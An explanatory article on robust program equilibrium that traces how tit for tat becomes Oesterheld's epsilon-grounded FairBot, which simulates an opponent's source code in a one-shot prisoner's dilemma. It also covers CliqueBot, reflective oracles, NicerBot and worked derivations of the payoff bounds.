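# Robust program equilibrium: turning iterated-game strategies into programs that read each other's source code

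## Games played by programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the source code of the other players' programs and then chooses an action for the player. Game theorists have studied these games since the 1980s, mainly for their effect on the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of two self-interested players ending up with an outcome that both dislike. Players who would defect on each other if they chose directly can submit programs that cooperate, and neither player then gains by submitting a different program.

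The earliest programs of this kind cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so even an extra space in one program's source code prevents cooperation. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a less fragile method, which turns a strategy for a repeated game into a program for a game played once.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

Two players choose at the same moment between cooperating and defecting. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R; if both defect, each receives the punishment P. A player who defects on a cooperator gets the temptation T and leaves the cooperator with the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. A common choice of numbers is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which gives this table, with the row player's payoff first:

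| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is better in both cases (it "strictly dominates" cooperation), so a player can choose it without predicting what the opponent will do. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player could gain by changing their own choice alone. Both players then get 1, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

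In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on game theory at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Repetition can discourage defection, because a player can respond to it by defecting in the next round, but it does not help perfectly rational players who know how many rounds there will be. They both defect in round 100 because no round follows it. In round 99 they know they will both defect in round 100 whatever they do now, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

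If the game instead stops after each round with probability ε and continues with probability 1 − ε, there is no fixed last round to reason back from. The chance of reaching round k is (1 − ε)^(k−1), so a payoff in that round is worth that fraction of the same payoff in the first round. A player who expected to play forever, but valued each round's payoff at only 1 − ε times the one before, would make the same calculations, so game theorists treat an uncertain ending and discounting as interchangeable. (John Nash had already pointed this out in his comments on a draft of Flood's report.) With ε = 0.05, the game lasts 20 rounds on average.

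The best-known strategy for this iterated game is tit for tat: cooperate in the first round, and from then on copy whatever the opponent did in the round before. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, the second of them against a field that knew the results of the first. One can see by arithmetic why it sustains cooperation. Tit for tat reacts only to the opponent's last move, so an opponent has just a few plans worth comparing:

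| Plan against tit for tat | Expected total at ε = 0.05 | Constant cooperation does at least as well if |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in every round | 3 × 20 = 60 | |
| Defect in every round | 5 + 19 × 1 = 24 | ε ≤ 1/2 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 51.3 | ε ≤ 1/3 |

The constant defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. The alternator does better, getting 5 in each odd round and 0 in each even round, when it cooperates and tit for tat retaliates. Both earn less than 60. With these payoffs, tit for tat is a best reply to itself as long as the chance of stopping after each round is no more than a third. If the chance is higher, the game is likely to end too soon for future cooperation to outweigh the gain from defecting now.

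Tit for tat is one of many strategies that can form an equilibrium in the iterated game. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, and a "folk theorem" (so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it) shows that the share of rounds with mutual cooperation in equilibrium can be anywhere from none to all. Tit for tat won Axelrod's tournaments, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it came fourteenth out of fifty in the closest replication, held about twenty years after his book. It matters for program games because of its mechanism, in which a player's choice of action changes what the other player does next.

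### Programs in place of promises

In a game played only once, players can't respond to each other's actions in a later round. A player might still want to make a conditional offer, such as "I will cooperate if you will", but this is not a well-defined move. If one player's rule is to do the same as the other, and the other's rule is to do the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both rules. If both players' rule is to do the same as the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules, and nothing determines which one occurs.

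In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) gave such offers an exact meaning by writing them as programs. He built on an observation from John von Neumann's 1945 description of an early computer's design, that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Because a program can also compare that file with another, a condition about the opponent can be written as a condition about the opponent's text.

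The formal set-up adds a second game on top of an ordinary game with players 1 to n. In the upper game, each player i submits a program pᵢ in some agreed language. The program has access to the texts of all the submitted programs and outputs an action for the lower game, or a probability for each action. Together, the programs (p₁, …, pₙ) determine each player's expected payoff Uᵢ(p₁, …, pₙ). They form a program equilibrium if they are a Nash equilibrium of the upper game, meaning that no player i can raise Uᵢ by switching to another program while the other players keep theirs. The lower game is still played only once, with simultaneous actions, so each program has access to the other programs' texts but not their actions when it selects its own.

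Several people arrived at this idea separately. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, credit McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988, Rubinstein in 1998 and Tennenholtz in 2004. McAfee's article was unpublished, and Howard added a note to *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* saying he had learned of it just as the paper was going to print. Howard took the idea of players who can see how their opponents think from Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying games between players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's entire text) written on their foreheads.

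The motives for this work differed. Howard wanted a clean model of an old and rather slippery argument for cooperating in the one-shot dilemma: two perfectly rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so both should cooperate. Tennenholtz had internet commerce in mind, where software already bid in auctions for its owners. Cooper and colleagues list as motivation AI agents whose source code others can inspect, smart contracts, and human institutions transparent enough to make commitments that depend on one another.

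### Cooperating with a copy

The program at the centre of this early work is very short. Howard called it MIRROR; its usual name now is CliqueBot.

```
if the opponent's source code is identical to this program's:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Two CliqueBots cooperate because their texts match, and each player earns 3. If one player submits any other program, the texts differ, so the opponent's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

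Defecting still gives a higher payoff than cooperating for any fixed action of the opponent. But this dominance does not carry over to programs, because a player who changes programs cannot hold the opponent's action fixed when the opponent's program reads the change. For example, DefectBot, which always defects, gets a payoff of 1 against CliqueBot, while another CliqueBot gets 3.

Howard tested this in an imaginary tournament of five MIRRORs and five constant defectors, in which each program meets every other once. His payoffs were slightly smaller (2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection). Each defector meets only defection and finishes with 9 points. Each MIRROR cooperates with its four copies and defects against the five defectors, finishing with 13. He also noted that a small group of newcomers could not exploit a population of MIRRORs, since almost everyone would defect against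 them.

To compare an opponent with itself, CliqueBot needs its own text, but it can't contain a full copy of itself because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Howard solved this with a standard trick from mathematical logic. His program consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and then repeats it inside quotation marks. Both checks use the same quotation, so the program doesn't need a full copy of itself. Howard printed a working version in 37 lines of BASIC. Tennenholtz's programming language avoids the problem by providing a built-in name for the program's own text.

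### Which payoffs an equilibrium can give

The same device can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation, and Tennenholtz worked out exactly which ones. His result uses the minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other players can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the opponent cooperates with probability q, the best response is to defect, which earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. The opponent minimizes this by setting q to zero, so the minimax payoff is 1.

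By Tennenholtz's folk theorem, a combination of payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by some choice of (possibly random) actions and it gives every player at least their minimax payoff. The name comes from the folk theorems for repeated games, where the threat of future punishment likewise deters deviation.

Take an unequal bargain in which player 1 cooperates 60% of the time and player 2 always cooperates. Player 1 expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 and player 2 expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8. Both figures exceed 1, so by the theorem some pair of programs must make the bargain stable. Both players can submit this one:

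```
if the other program differs from this one:
    defect
else if this is player 1's program:
    cooperate with probability 0.6, otherwise defect
else:
    cooperate
```

Both players submit the same text, and the program looks up the player's number to decide which line applies. If player 1 cooperated 60% of the time no matter what, player 2 could defect and expect 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. But to defect, player 2 would have to submit a different program, which would trigger the first line and leave player 2 with at most 1. Player 2 therefore can't do better than 1.8. The same threat deters player 1 from always defecting to get the full 5. With more than two players, the program stores a punishment for each possible deviator, and all the other players carry it out.

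The bargain could be much worse for player 2. If player 1 cooperates only a third of the time, player 2's expected payoff is exactly 1 and player 1's is about 4.33, and this is still an equilibrium. The same outcome with the players' roles swapped is also an equilibrium, as is mutual defection. The theorem therefore shows which outcomes could be stable but doesn't help the players choose among them.

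It also restricts randomness. The programs draw their random numbers independently, so they cannot toss a common coin to take turns. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 this doesn't matter, because independent randomising can reach every average of the four outcomes. But if the reward for mutual cooperation falls to 2, players who randomise independently can get at most 2.125 each, by both cooperating three quarters of the time. With a common coin, they could alternate between the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates and expect 2.5 each. According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Kalai and colleagues later proved a folk theorem that covers correlated play in a more general model of commitments.

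### What an extra space does

All of these equilibria require the two players to submit the same text, character for character. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld gives Filan two examples of how this can fail. One player may leave an extra space. Or one player may write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". These express the same policy, and both players were hoping for cooperation, but both programs defect because their texts differ.

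Howard had already noticed this problem in 1988. Adding spaces to his BASIC program, and changing the stored copy to match, produces a second type that cooperates with its own kind and defects against the first. The losses grow quickly as variants multiply. If ten versions of CliqueBot are equally common, a program meets its own version one time in ten, so its expected payoff is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, barely more than the 1 it would get if everybody had submitted DefectBot. Coordination is even harder in the 60% bargain, where the players must agree on the number 0.6 as well as on the program's exact text.

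Players who can talk beforehand can agree on the text of their programs. This is much harder for people who write their programs independently, perhaps years apart and for more complicated purposes than a single prisoner's dilemma. In the abstract of his 2018 paper, Oesterheld calls Tennenholtz's equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice".

Howard suggested loosening the comparison by checking only the subroutine that the opponent uses for the prisoner's dilemma, so that two programs could differ in everything else and still cooperate. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, extended Howard's program to recognise similar programs as well as copies. Both approaches still exclude cooperative programs that are not similar enough. Tennenholtz's language hardly allows for anything better. He left out loops so that every program would finish,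 and although the language can compare program texts, it has no command for running the opponent's program to find out what it does.

Simulating the opponent is a natural way to reward cooperative behaviour regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Howard also considered this, but found that if each program begins by simulating the other, the simulations nest forever and neither program reaches a decision. He could avoid this only by making the players unequal. A program on a fast computer can predict what a program on a slow one will do and copy it, so the slow program does best to cooperate. Two equally fast programs of this kind would still simulate each other forever. In later proposals, programs search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Oesterheld kept the simulation and avoided the infinite regress by adapting the uncertain ending of the iterated game, so that his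 program occasionally cooperates without looking at the opponent.

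## Writing tit for tat as a program

Tit for tat copies the opponent's last move. A game played once has no last move, but a program can find out what the opponent's program does by running it. The obvious way to write tit for tat as a program is therefore:

```
run the opponent's program, with this program as its opponent
return whatever action it returned
```

This copying program works well against an opponent that decides without simulating anything. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, so the other player can choose between a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Oesterheld told Filan that the program would work if one player submitted it first and the other then chose a reply. In a program game, though, the players submit at the same time, and both may submit the copying program.

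### Programs that call each other for ever

When two copying programs play each other, player 1's program starts by running player 2's, which starts by running player 1's, and so on. Each call waits for the one inside it, so none ever returns an action.

The rules of the game must cover this case. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, assumes either that programs always halt or that a program that doesn't halt plays a default action, such as defection. If the default is defection, two copying programs earn 1 each, the same as two DefectBots.

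One possible repair is for the program to check first whether the opponent's text is identical to its own, and cooperate if it is. This brings back the problem with CliqueBot, because two copying programs that differ by a space would still call each other forever. Another repair is to stop after a fixed amount of computing and play a simple default move, but an opponent could then waste time on purpose to trigger the default.

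A third repair is to number the programs. Copier 0 always cooperates, Copier 1 runs the opponent against Copier 0, Copier 2 runs the opponent against Copier 1, and so on. Any two of these programs halt and cooperate, because each run lowers one of their two numbers until one reaches zero. But Copier 3 bases its decision on how the opponent treats Copier 2. If player 1 submits Copier 3, player 2 can exploit this by submitting a program that defects against Copier 3 and cooperates with everything else. Copier 3 runs that program against Copier 2, receives "cooperate", and cooperates, so player 2 gets 5 and player 1 gets 0.

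Avoiding this requires the simulated opponent to face exactly the same program as in the real game. The chain of calls must still end, so the program needs a stopping rule that doesn't depend on how deep in the chain it is.

### A small chance of not looking

The ε-grounded FairBot stops at random:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the opponent's program, with this program as its opponent
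    return whatever action it returned
```

The text is the same at every depth, and each call has the same small chance of ending the chain. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* shows that the whole program takes only a few lines of Python. The program must pass its own source code to the opponent's program. Oesterheld usually assumes that the game supplies each program with its own text, but this assumption isn't necessary, because a program can also reproduce its own text with the quotation trick that Howard used. Oesterheld wrote a version of the FairBot in Scheme that does this.

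Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Each call draws a random number between 0 and 1, and cooperates without looking if the number is below 0.05. To determine player 1's action, the computer might go through these five calls:

| Call | Program running | Number drawn | What it does | Action it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1's | 0.62 | Runs player 2's program | Cooperate |
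| 2 | Player 2's | 0.31 | Runs player 1's program | Cooperate |
| 3 | Player 1's | 0.88 | Runs player 2's program | Cooperate |
| 4 | Player 2's | 0.17 | Runs player 1's program | Cooperate |
| 5 | Player 1's | 0.03 | Cooperates without looking | Cooperate |

The last column fills in from the bottom because each of the first four calls must wait for the next one to return. Call 5 draws 0.03 and cooperates. Call 4 copies that action, call 3 copies call 4, and so on up to call 1, whose result is player 1's actual move. A chain has exactly five calls with probability 0.95⁴ × 0.05, or about 4%.

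Player 2's move comes from a separate chain of calls that starts with player 2's program and draws its own random numbers. The chain's length doesn't affect the result, because the innermost call always cooperates and every other call copies the move it receives. Two of these programs therefore cooperate with certainty, although each has only a 5% chance of cooperating without running the other.

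This argument assumes that the chain ends. Let N be the number of calls. For the chain to go beyond k calls, each of the first k draws must fail to trigger the ε clause. The draws are independent, so

P(N > k) = (1 − ε)^k.

An endless chain would have to go beyond every k, so its probability can't exceed (1 − ε)^k for any k. This bound approaches zero as k grows, so the probability is exactly zero, although an endless chain is still conceivable, just as a fair coin could conceivably land heads for ever. With ε = 0.05, about 36% of chains go beyond 20 calls and 0.6% go beyond 100. The average length is 1/ε, or 20 calls, so a smaller ε means a longer running time.

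The proof also relies on each call starting at most one other call. If two programs each ran the other twice, the calls would branch, and new calls could start faster than the ε clause ended them. Cooper and colleagues point out that Oesterheld's programs therefore can't run more than one simulation when they face each other.

Computer programs are usually deterministic, so Oesterheld models "with probability ε" by giving each program an endless string of random zeros and ones as an extra input. For ε = 1/16, the program cooperates if the first four digits are all zero, which happens one time in sixteen. Each nested call needs fresh digits. If two identical FairBots reused the digits from the first call, every call would reach the same result, and the chain would either stop at once or never stop.

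### How the program resembles tit for tat

Each of tit for tat's two rules has a counterpart in the program. In the first round, tit for tat cooperates because it has no earlier move to copy, and the ε clause corresponds to this rule. In every later round, tit for tat copies the opponent's last move, and the simulated action corresponds to that move. In his abstract, Oesterheld writes that both "start" by cooperating and then copy what the opponent did in "the last round", and the quotation marks are his.

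The calls start in the opposite order to the rounds. Call 5 in the example started last but produced an action first, so it corresponds to round 1. Call 1 corresponds to round 5, the last round of the imagined game.

Each call also computes only one player's move, whereas both players move in every round of the iterated game. Player 1's move in round 5 depends only on player 2's move in round 4, which depends only on player 1's move in round 3, and so on back to the start. The chain computes only these moves, because the others have no effect on player 1's move in round 5.

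The payoffs also match those of the iterated game. DefectBot always defects against the FairBot, and the FairBot cooperates only if its ε clause comes up on the first draw. With ε = 0.05, DefectBot's expected payoff is therefore 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, and the FairBot's is 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. In the iterated game with the same ε, a constant defector earns a total of 24 on average against tit for tat, which earns 19. Dividing these totals by the average length of 20 rounds gives the same payoffs, 1.2 and 0.95.

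The FairBot does what tit for tat would do in the final round of a game that ends after each round with probability ε. Such a game reaches round k with probability (1 − ε)^(k−1), so the expected total payoff weights round k by that probability. Round k is the final round with probability ε(1 − ε)^(k−1), so the expected payoff in the final round is ε times the expected total.

It remains an analogy, because no earlier round took place. Nobody received a payoff in call 4, and player 2 made no earlier move for player 1 to remember. The "last move" is a calculation of what player 2's program does in the present game. In the iterated game, a defection always goes unpunished for one round, because tit for tat can retaliate only in the next. In the program game, the response comes in the same round as the defection, which goes unanswered only in the 5% of cases where the FairBot cooperates without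 simulating player 2's program.

A strategy for the iterated game can respond only to moves, but a program can also respond to its opponent's text. CliqueBot, for example, defects against the FairBot because their texts differ. The FairBot runs CliqueBot, receives "defect", and copies it 95% of the time, so the two programs mostly defect on each other even though each would cooperate with a copy of itself. Two FairBots that differ only in spacing or variable names still cooperate, because neither compares texts.

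### NicerBot and the reflective oracle

Jessica Taylor described essentially the same program in a forum comment and called it NicerBot. NicerBot cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. It gets the opponent's probability from a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, instead of running the opponent's program.

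Taylor had helped to develop these oracles. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) objected that classical game theory gives players a special status by listing them in the description of a game, when real players are no more fundamental than rocks or clouds. They wanted a theory in which other players are an ordinary part of an agent's surroundings. Modelling both the players and their surroundings as ordinary computer programs doesn't achieve this, for much the same reason that two programs that try to copy each other never finish running.

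The oracle takes a program and a number p, and answers whether the program cooperates with probability greater than p. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, either answer is allowed, and the oracle may choose between them at random. The program it is given may itself consult the oracle.

The exception for exact equality prevents contradictions. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will cooperate with probability greater than 1/2, then defects if the answer is yes and cooperates if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always defect, and if it always answered no, the program would always cooperate, so the answer would be wrong either way. But the oracle can answer yes with probability 1/2. The program then cooperates with probability exactly 1/2, and both answers are permissible.

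The benefit, according to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, is that agents with a reflective oracle can reason consistently about any other agents that have one. Ordinary programs can't replace the oracle, but it is "limit-computable", meaning that a program can keep revising its answers and eventually settle on the right ones without ever detecting that it has done so.

NicerBot needs one question to match its opponent's probability of cooperating. It can draw p at random between 0 and 1, ask whether the opponent cooperates with probability greater than p, and cooperate if the answer is yes. If the opponent cooperates 70% of the time, p falls below 0.7 in 70% of cases, so NicerBot also cooperates 70% of the time.

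When two NicerBots meet, let x and y be their probabilities of cooperating. Each probability depends on the other:

x = ε + (1 − ε)y

y = ε + (1 − ε)x

The equations are easier to solve in terms of the probabilities of defecting, 1 − x and 1 − y. Subtracting both sides of each equation from 1 gives

1 − x = (1 − ε)(1 − y)

1 − y = (1 − ε)(1 − x)

and putting the second into the first gives

1 − x = (1 − ε)²(1 − x).

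With ε = 0.05, this requires the probability of defecting to equal 0.9025 times itself, so it must be zero. Therefore x = 1, and y = 1 by the same argument. Full cooperation is the only pair of probabilities the oracle can report consistently.

If ε = 0, the equations reduce to x = y and y = x, so any shared probability of cooperation, such as 1, 0.3 or 0, is consistent. Filan made this point about the plain copying program in his conversation with Oesterheld, saying that with reflective oracles it could work, "depending on the reflective oracle". In the version that runs its opponent, the ε clause ends an otherwise endless chain of calls. In the oracle version, where the oracle always gives an answer, the clause instead rules out every consistent answer except mutual cooperation.

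The clause leads to cooperation only because cooperation is the action written into it. If both programs instead defected with probability ε and otherwise copied each other's simulated action, the same algebra would give x = y = 0. The chain of simulations would end in defection, and each program up the chain would copy it.

The two players don't have to agree on ε. If player 1 uses ε₁ and player 2 uses ε₂, the combined equation becomes

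1 − x = (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)(1 − x).

With ε₁ = 0.05 and ε₂ = 0.2, the factor is 0.76, and x must again equal 1. Only one of the two ε values needs to be positive. Oesterheld states this for the simulating version, where the chain of calls also shows it. If player 1 submits the plain copying program and player 2 submits the ε-grounded FairBot, only player 2's calls can end the chain, but player 2 makes every second call. The players therefore need much less coordination than two players with CliqueBots.

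The exact form of the rule matters. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a forum post from no later than March 2017, describes NicerBot as adding ε to its opponent's expected probability of cooperating and cooperating with the resulting probability. The post objects that NicerBot is not a best response to itself, which is correct for the rule as stated there. With ε = 0.05, an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time is already certain to receive cooperation, so its expected payoff is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.1, slightly more than the 3 it would get from cooperating fully. Under Taylor's rule, the same opponent receives cooperation with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9525, and its expected payoff is about 2.96. The amount Taylor's rule adds shrinks as the opponent becomes more cooperative, so defecting even a few percent of the time still reduces the cooperation the opponent receives.

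The post proposes a replacement, ProbabilisticFairBot, that is close to the ε-grounded FairBot. It receives a prediction of the opponent's action and copies the predicted action, or cooperates if the prediction is empty. An empty prediction has probability zero in the game itself, but the rule for it still determines the outcome because the post generates predictions by starting from an empty one and letting the two programs respond in turn.

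### Where the idea came from

The earliest dated version of the program is from 2013, when members of an online forum were preparing for a tournament in which prisoner's dilemma programs could read each other's source code. One member posted code for MimicBot, which simulated the opponent playing against MimicBot and copied the opponent's move. With probability ε, it cooperated instead, to avoid simulating forever. The member calculated that the simulations would be 1/ε deep on average, asked whether there was any literature on such a program, and suggested "PsychicTitForTatBot" as another name. Someone replied that, as far as they knew, research on program equilibrium had not dealt with random strategies. The same idea, with a 1% chance of cooperating, came up in another forum discussion, about an evolutionary tournament.

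NicerBot came from a different line of work. Stuart Armstrong's post *reflective oracles and superationality* grew out of a conversation with Taylor when researchers from her group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, visited FHI. Superrationality is Douglas Hofstadter's term for the kind of argument Howard had wanted to model, in which players cooperate because they expect to choose alike. Researchers had recently shown that agents with reflective oracles could reach Nash equilibria by reasoning about each other, and Armstrong wanted to know whether such agents could do better.

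He proposed a program that queries the oracle for both players' probabilities and checks whether a small change would benefit both players. If one would, the program makes its part of the change with probability ε, and otherwise acts as the oracle predicted. The oracle's prediction must still be correct after the program responds to it. This rules out a prediction of mutual defection, because both players would gain from more cooperation and the program would cooperate slightly more often than predicted. The only remaining outcomes are those that can't be improved for both players.

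Against a player who always defects, however, this rule leads the program to cooperate almost all the time. The defector then gets 5 and can't do any better, so no change would benefit both players. Armstrong therefore added a minimum acceptable payoff, below which the program mostly defects. Small improvements are available in the prisoner's dilemma, but his method could get stuck in other games. His example is a stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. If both are hunting hares, they can't improve their position by small steps, because they gain from hunting stag only once at least one of them is already quite likely to do it.

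Taylor presented NicerBot in a comment on the post to explain how the method worked in the prisoner's dilemma. NicerBot keeps the small push towards cooperation but needs neither a search for improvements nor a minimum payoff, because copying the opponent already limits what a defector can gain. In a reply, one commenter identified it as a special case of Armstrong's program. Taylor's comment was probably written between 2015, when Fallenstein and colleagues published their paper, and March 2017, when others were already discussing NicerBot by name.

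Oesterheld's paper is dated November 2018 and appeared in the 2019 volume of *Theory and Decision*, so later work cites it under either year. A footnote credits Taylor's comment, and the paper also cites a private conversation with Abram Demski. Like MimicBot, Oesterheld's program runs its opponent, so it doesn't need an oracle. He mainly added a general method for turning repeated-game strategies, including tit for tat, into programs for two-player games, and a proof that these programs inherit properties of the strategies they come from.

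## Choosing the probability of cooperating without looking

At ε = 0, the ε-grounded FairBot is the plain copying program, which never halts against itself. At ε = 1, it is CooperateBot, which an opponent can defect against without being punished. For any ε in between, two FairBots earn 3 each when they play each other. Large values are ruled out because the opponent would do better by submitting a different program, and very small values make the programs run for a long time.

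### What an opponent gains by defecting

An opponent's program can be as complicated as its author likes, but only one fact about it affects the payoffs, which is its probability q of cooperating with the FairBot. The FairBot runs the program on the same inputs as in the real game. Nothing in those inputs marks the run as a simulation, so the program cooperates with probability q in both runs, each time with fresh random numbers. (A program that never halts counts as one that defects, if defection is the default.) The FairBot therefore cooperates with probability

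p = ε + (1 − ε)q.

In the prisoner's dilemma that Oesterheld described to Filan on AXRP, each player either keeps 1 or gives the other player 3, so T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A player who submits DefectBot gains 1 by keeping the money, whatever the FairBot does. But DefectBot receives the gift of 3 only if the FairBot cooperates without looking, which happens with probability ε, so the player loses 3(1 − ε) on average. Defecting brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − ε) is at least 1, so ε can be at most 2/3. A program that defects half the time has half the gain and half the loss, so the same limit applies to it.

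Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) states that, for these payoffs, two FairBots are in equilibrium if both ε values lie between 0 and 2/3 and at least one is positive. At exactly 2/3, the gain and the loss cancel out. The opponent then earns 3 whatever it does, so every choice, including cooperating, is a best response.

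With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain from defecting is no longer constant. It is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. To find the limit for any prisoner's dilemma, one can write out the opponent's expected payoff over the four possible outcomes:

U = qpR + q(1 − p)S + (1 − q)pT + (1 − q)(1 − p)P.

Let d = 1 − q be the opponent's probability of defecting. The FairBot then defects with probability (1 − ε)d, and collecting terms gives

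U = R + d[(T − R) − (1 − ε)(R − S)] + (1 − ε)d²[(R − S) − (T − P)].

The term in d covers two separate events. The opponent may defect in the real game, which raises its payoff by T − R if the FairBot cooperates. The opponent may also defect in the simulation, which makes the FairBot defect and lowers the opponent's payoff by R − S if the opponent cooperates in the real game. If d is small, these events rarely happen together, and the term in d² corrects for the cases when they do.

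For the two FairBots to be in equilibrium, U must not exceed R for any d between 0 and 1. Dividing U − R by d leaves an expression that changes in a straight line as d increases, so it is enough to check the two ends. As d approaches 0, the condition is that (1 − ε)(R − S) must be at least T − R. At d = 1 it is that (1 − ε)(T − P) must be at least T − R. Solving each for ε gives

ε ≤ min{(R − P)/(T − P), (2R − S − T)/(R − S)}.

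The first fraction is the largest ε that deters constant defection, and the second is the largest that deters occasional defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they are 1/2 and 1/3, so ε can be at most 1/3. Each player's ε determines what the other player could gain by defecting, so both values must satisfy the condition.

If ε is between the two limits, an opponent can profit from defecting occasionally but not from always defecting. At ε = 0.4, for example, an opponent that defects with probability d earns U = 3 + 0.2d − 0.6d². DefectBot earns 2.6, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, but a program that defects one time in six earns about 3.02.

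The order of the limits can also reverse. If T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, the limit on ε is 1/2 for constant defection and 3/4 for occasional defection. At ε = 0.6, DefectBot earns 4.2, more than the 4 it would get by cooperating, while a program that defects half the time earns 3.9.

### The same limits as for tit for tat

The limits of 1/2 and 1/3 are also the ones for tit for tat in the iterated game, where they came from constant defection and from alternating between defecting and cooperating. The general formulas match too. Let w = 1 − ε be the probability of another round, or equivalently the discount factor. A constant defector gets T once and P from then on, which is no better than constant cooperation if

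T + wP/(1 − w) ≤ R/(1 − w), or w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

An alternator gets T and then S, over and over. This is no better than getting R in both rounds if

T + wS ≤ R + wR, or w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Substituting 1 − ε for w in these gives the two limits on ε. Axelrod names the same two deviations in a passage quoted in *The evolution of cooperation* (2022), reading notes on his book of the same name.

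Alternation sets a limit in the program game even though that game has no rounds. A program that cooperates with probability q corresponds to an iterated-game player who cooperates with probability q in every round, regardless of what happened before. If that player rarely defects, its defections are isolated. Like each of the alternator's defections, each one gains T − R in one round and, if there is another round, loses R − S in the next. The two players therefore break even at the same value of ε, although they earn different amounts at other values.

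The limit on ε from occasional defection is above zero only if 2R > S + T. Definitions of the iterated prisoner's dilemma often include this condition, which means that two players do better by cooperating in every round than by taking turns exploiting each other. If the condition fails, no positive ε makes two FairBots an equilibrium.

Suppose the reward for mutual cooperation is 2 instead of 3, with the other payoffs unchanged. Against a FairBot with ε = 0.05, an opponent does best by defecting about 29% of the time, which earns it 2.16. The FairBot's player gets 2.09, which is also slightly more than under mutual cooperation. Copying the opponent doesn't discourage this kind of defection.

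### Payoffs against particular opponents

With the usual payoffs and ε = 0.05, the formula becomes U = 3 − 0.85d − 0.95d². Swapping T and S in the sum over the four outcomes gives the FairBot's own payoff.

| Opponent | Opponent's chance of cooperating | FairBot's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another ε-grounded FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| CooperateBot | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| A program that flips a fair coin | 0.5 | 2.21 | 2.34 |
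| DefectBot | 0 | 0.95 | 1.20 |

On average, the FairBot never earns more than its opponent, because it is always at least as likely to cooperate, and a player who defects on a cooperator finishes T − S ahead. The opponent's average lead is ε(1 − q)(T − S), which is largest for DefectBot, at 0.25. Oesterheld described tit for tat to Filan as very slightly exploitable in this sense. But this lead is no reason to submit DefectBot, since a player who cares only about their own payoff would rather get 3 by cooperating than 1.20 by defecting.

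A smaller ε reduces the lead and brings the FairBot's payoff against DefectBot closer to 1, the most any program can get against DefectBot. The shortfall is ε(P − S), or 0.05 here.

On AXRP, Oesterheld also asked how severely a program should respond to an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time instead of always. He said that game theory doesn't give a clear answer. CliqueBot would defect every time. The FairBot responds almost in proportion, defecting 4.75% of the time. The opponent still has a reason to stop defecting, but the players keep nearly all the benefits of cooperation.

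### The cost of a small ε

The average chain of 1/ε calls includes the first call. Filan's more exact figure of (1 − ε)/ε counts only the simulations, of which there are 19 on average at ε = 0.05. Counting both players' chains, the computer makes about 40 calls in all. Lowering ε increases this number quickly and does less and less to improve the incentives:

| ε | Average calls per chain | Chance of more than 100 simulations | DefectBot's payoff | FairBot's payoff against DefectBot |
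|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | Practically zero | 2.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.002% | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.6% | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 36% | 1.04 | 0.99 |
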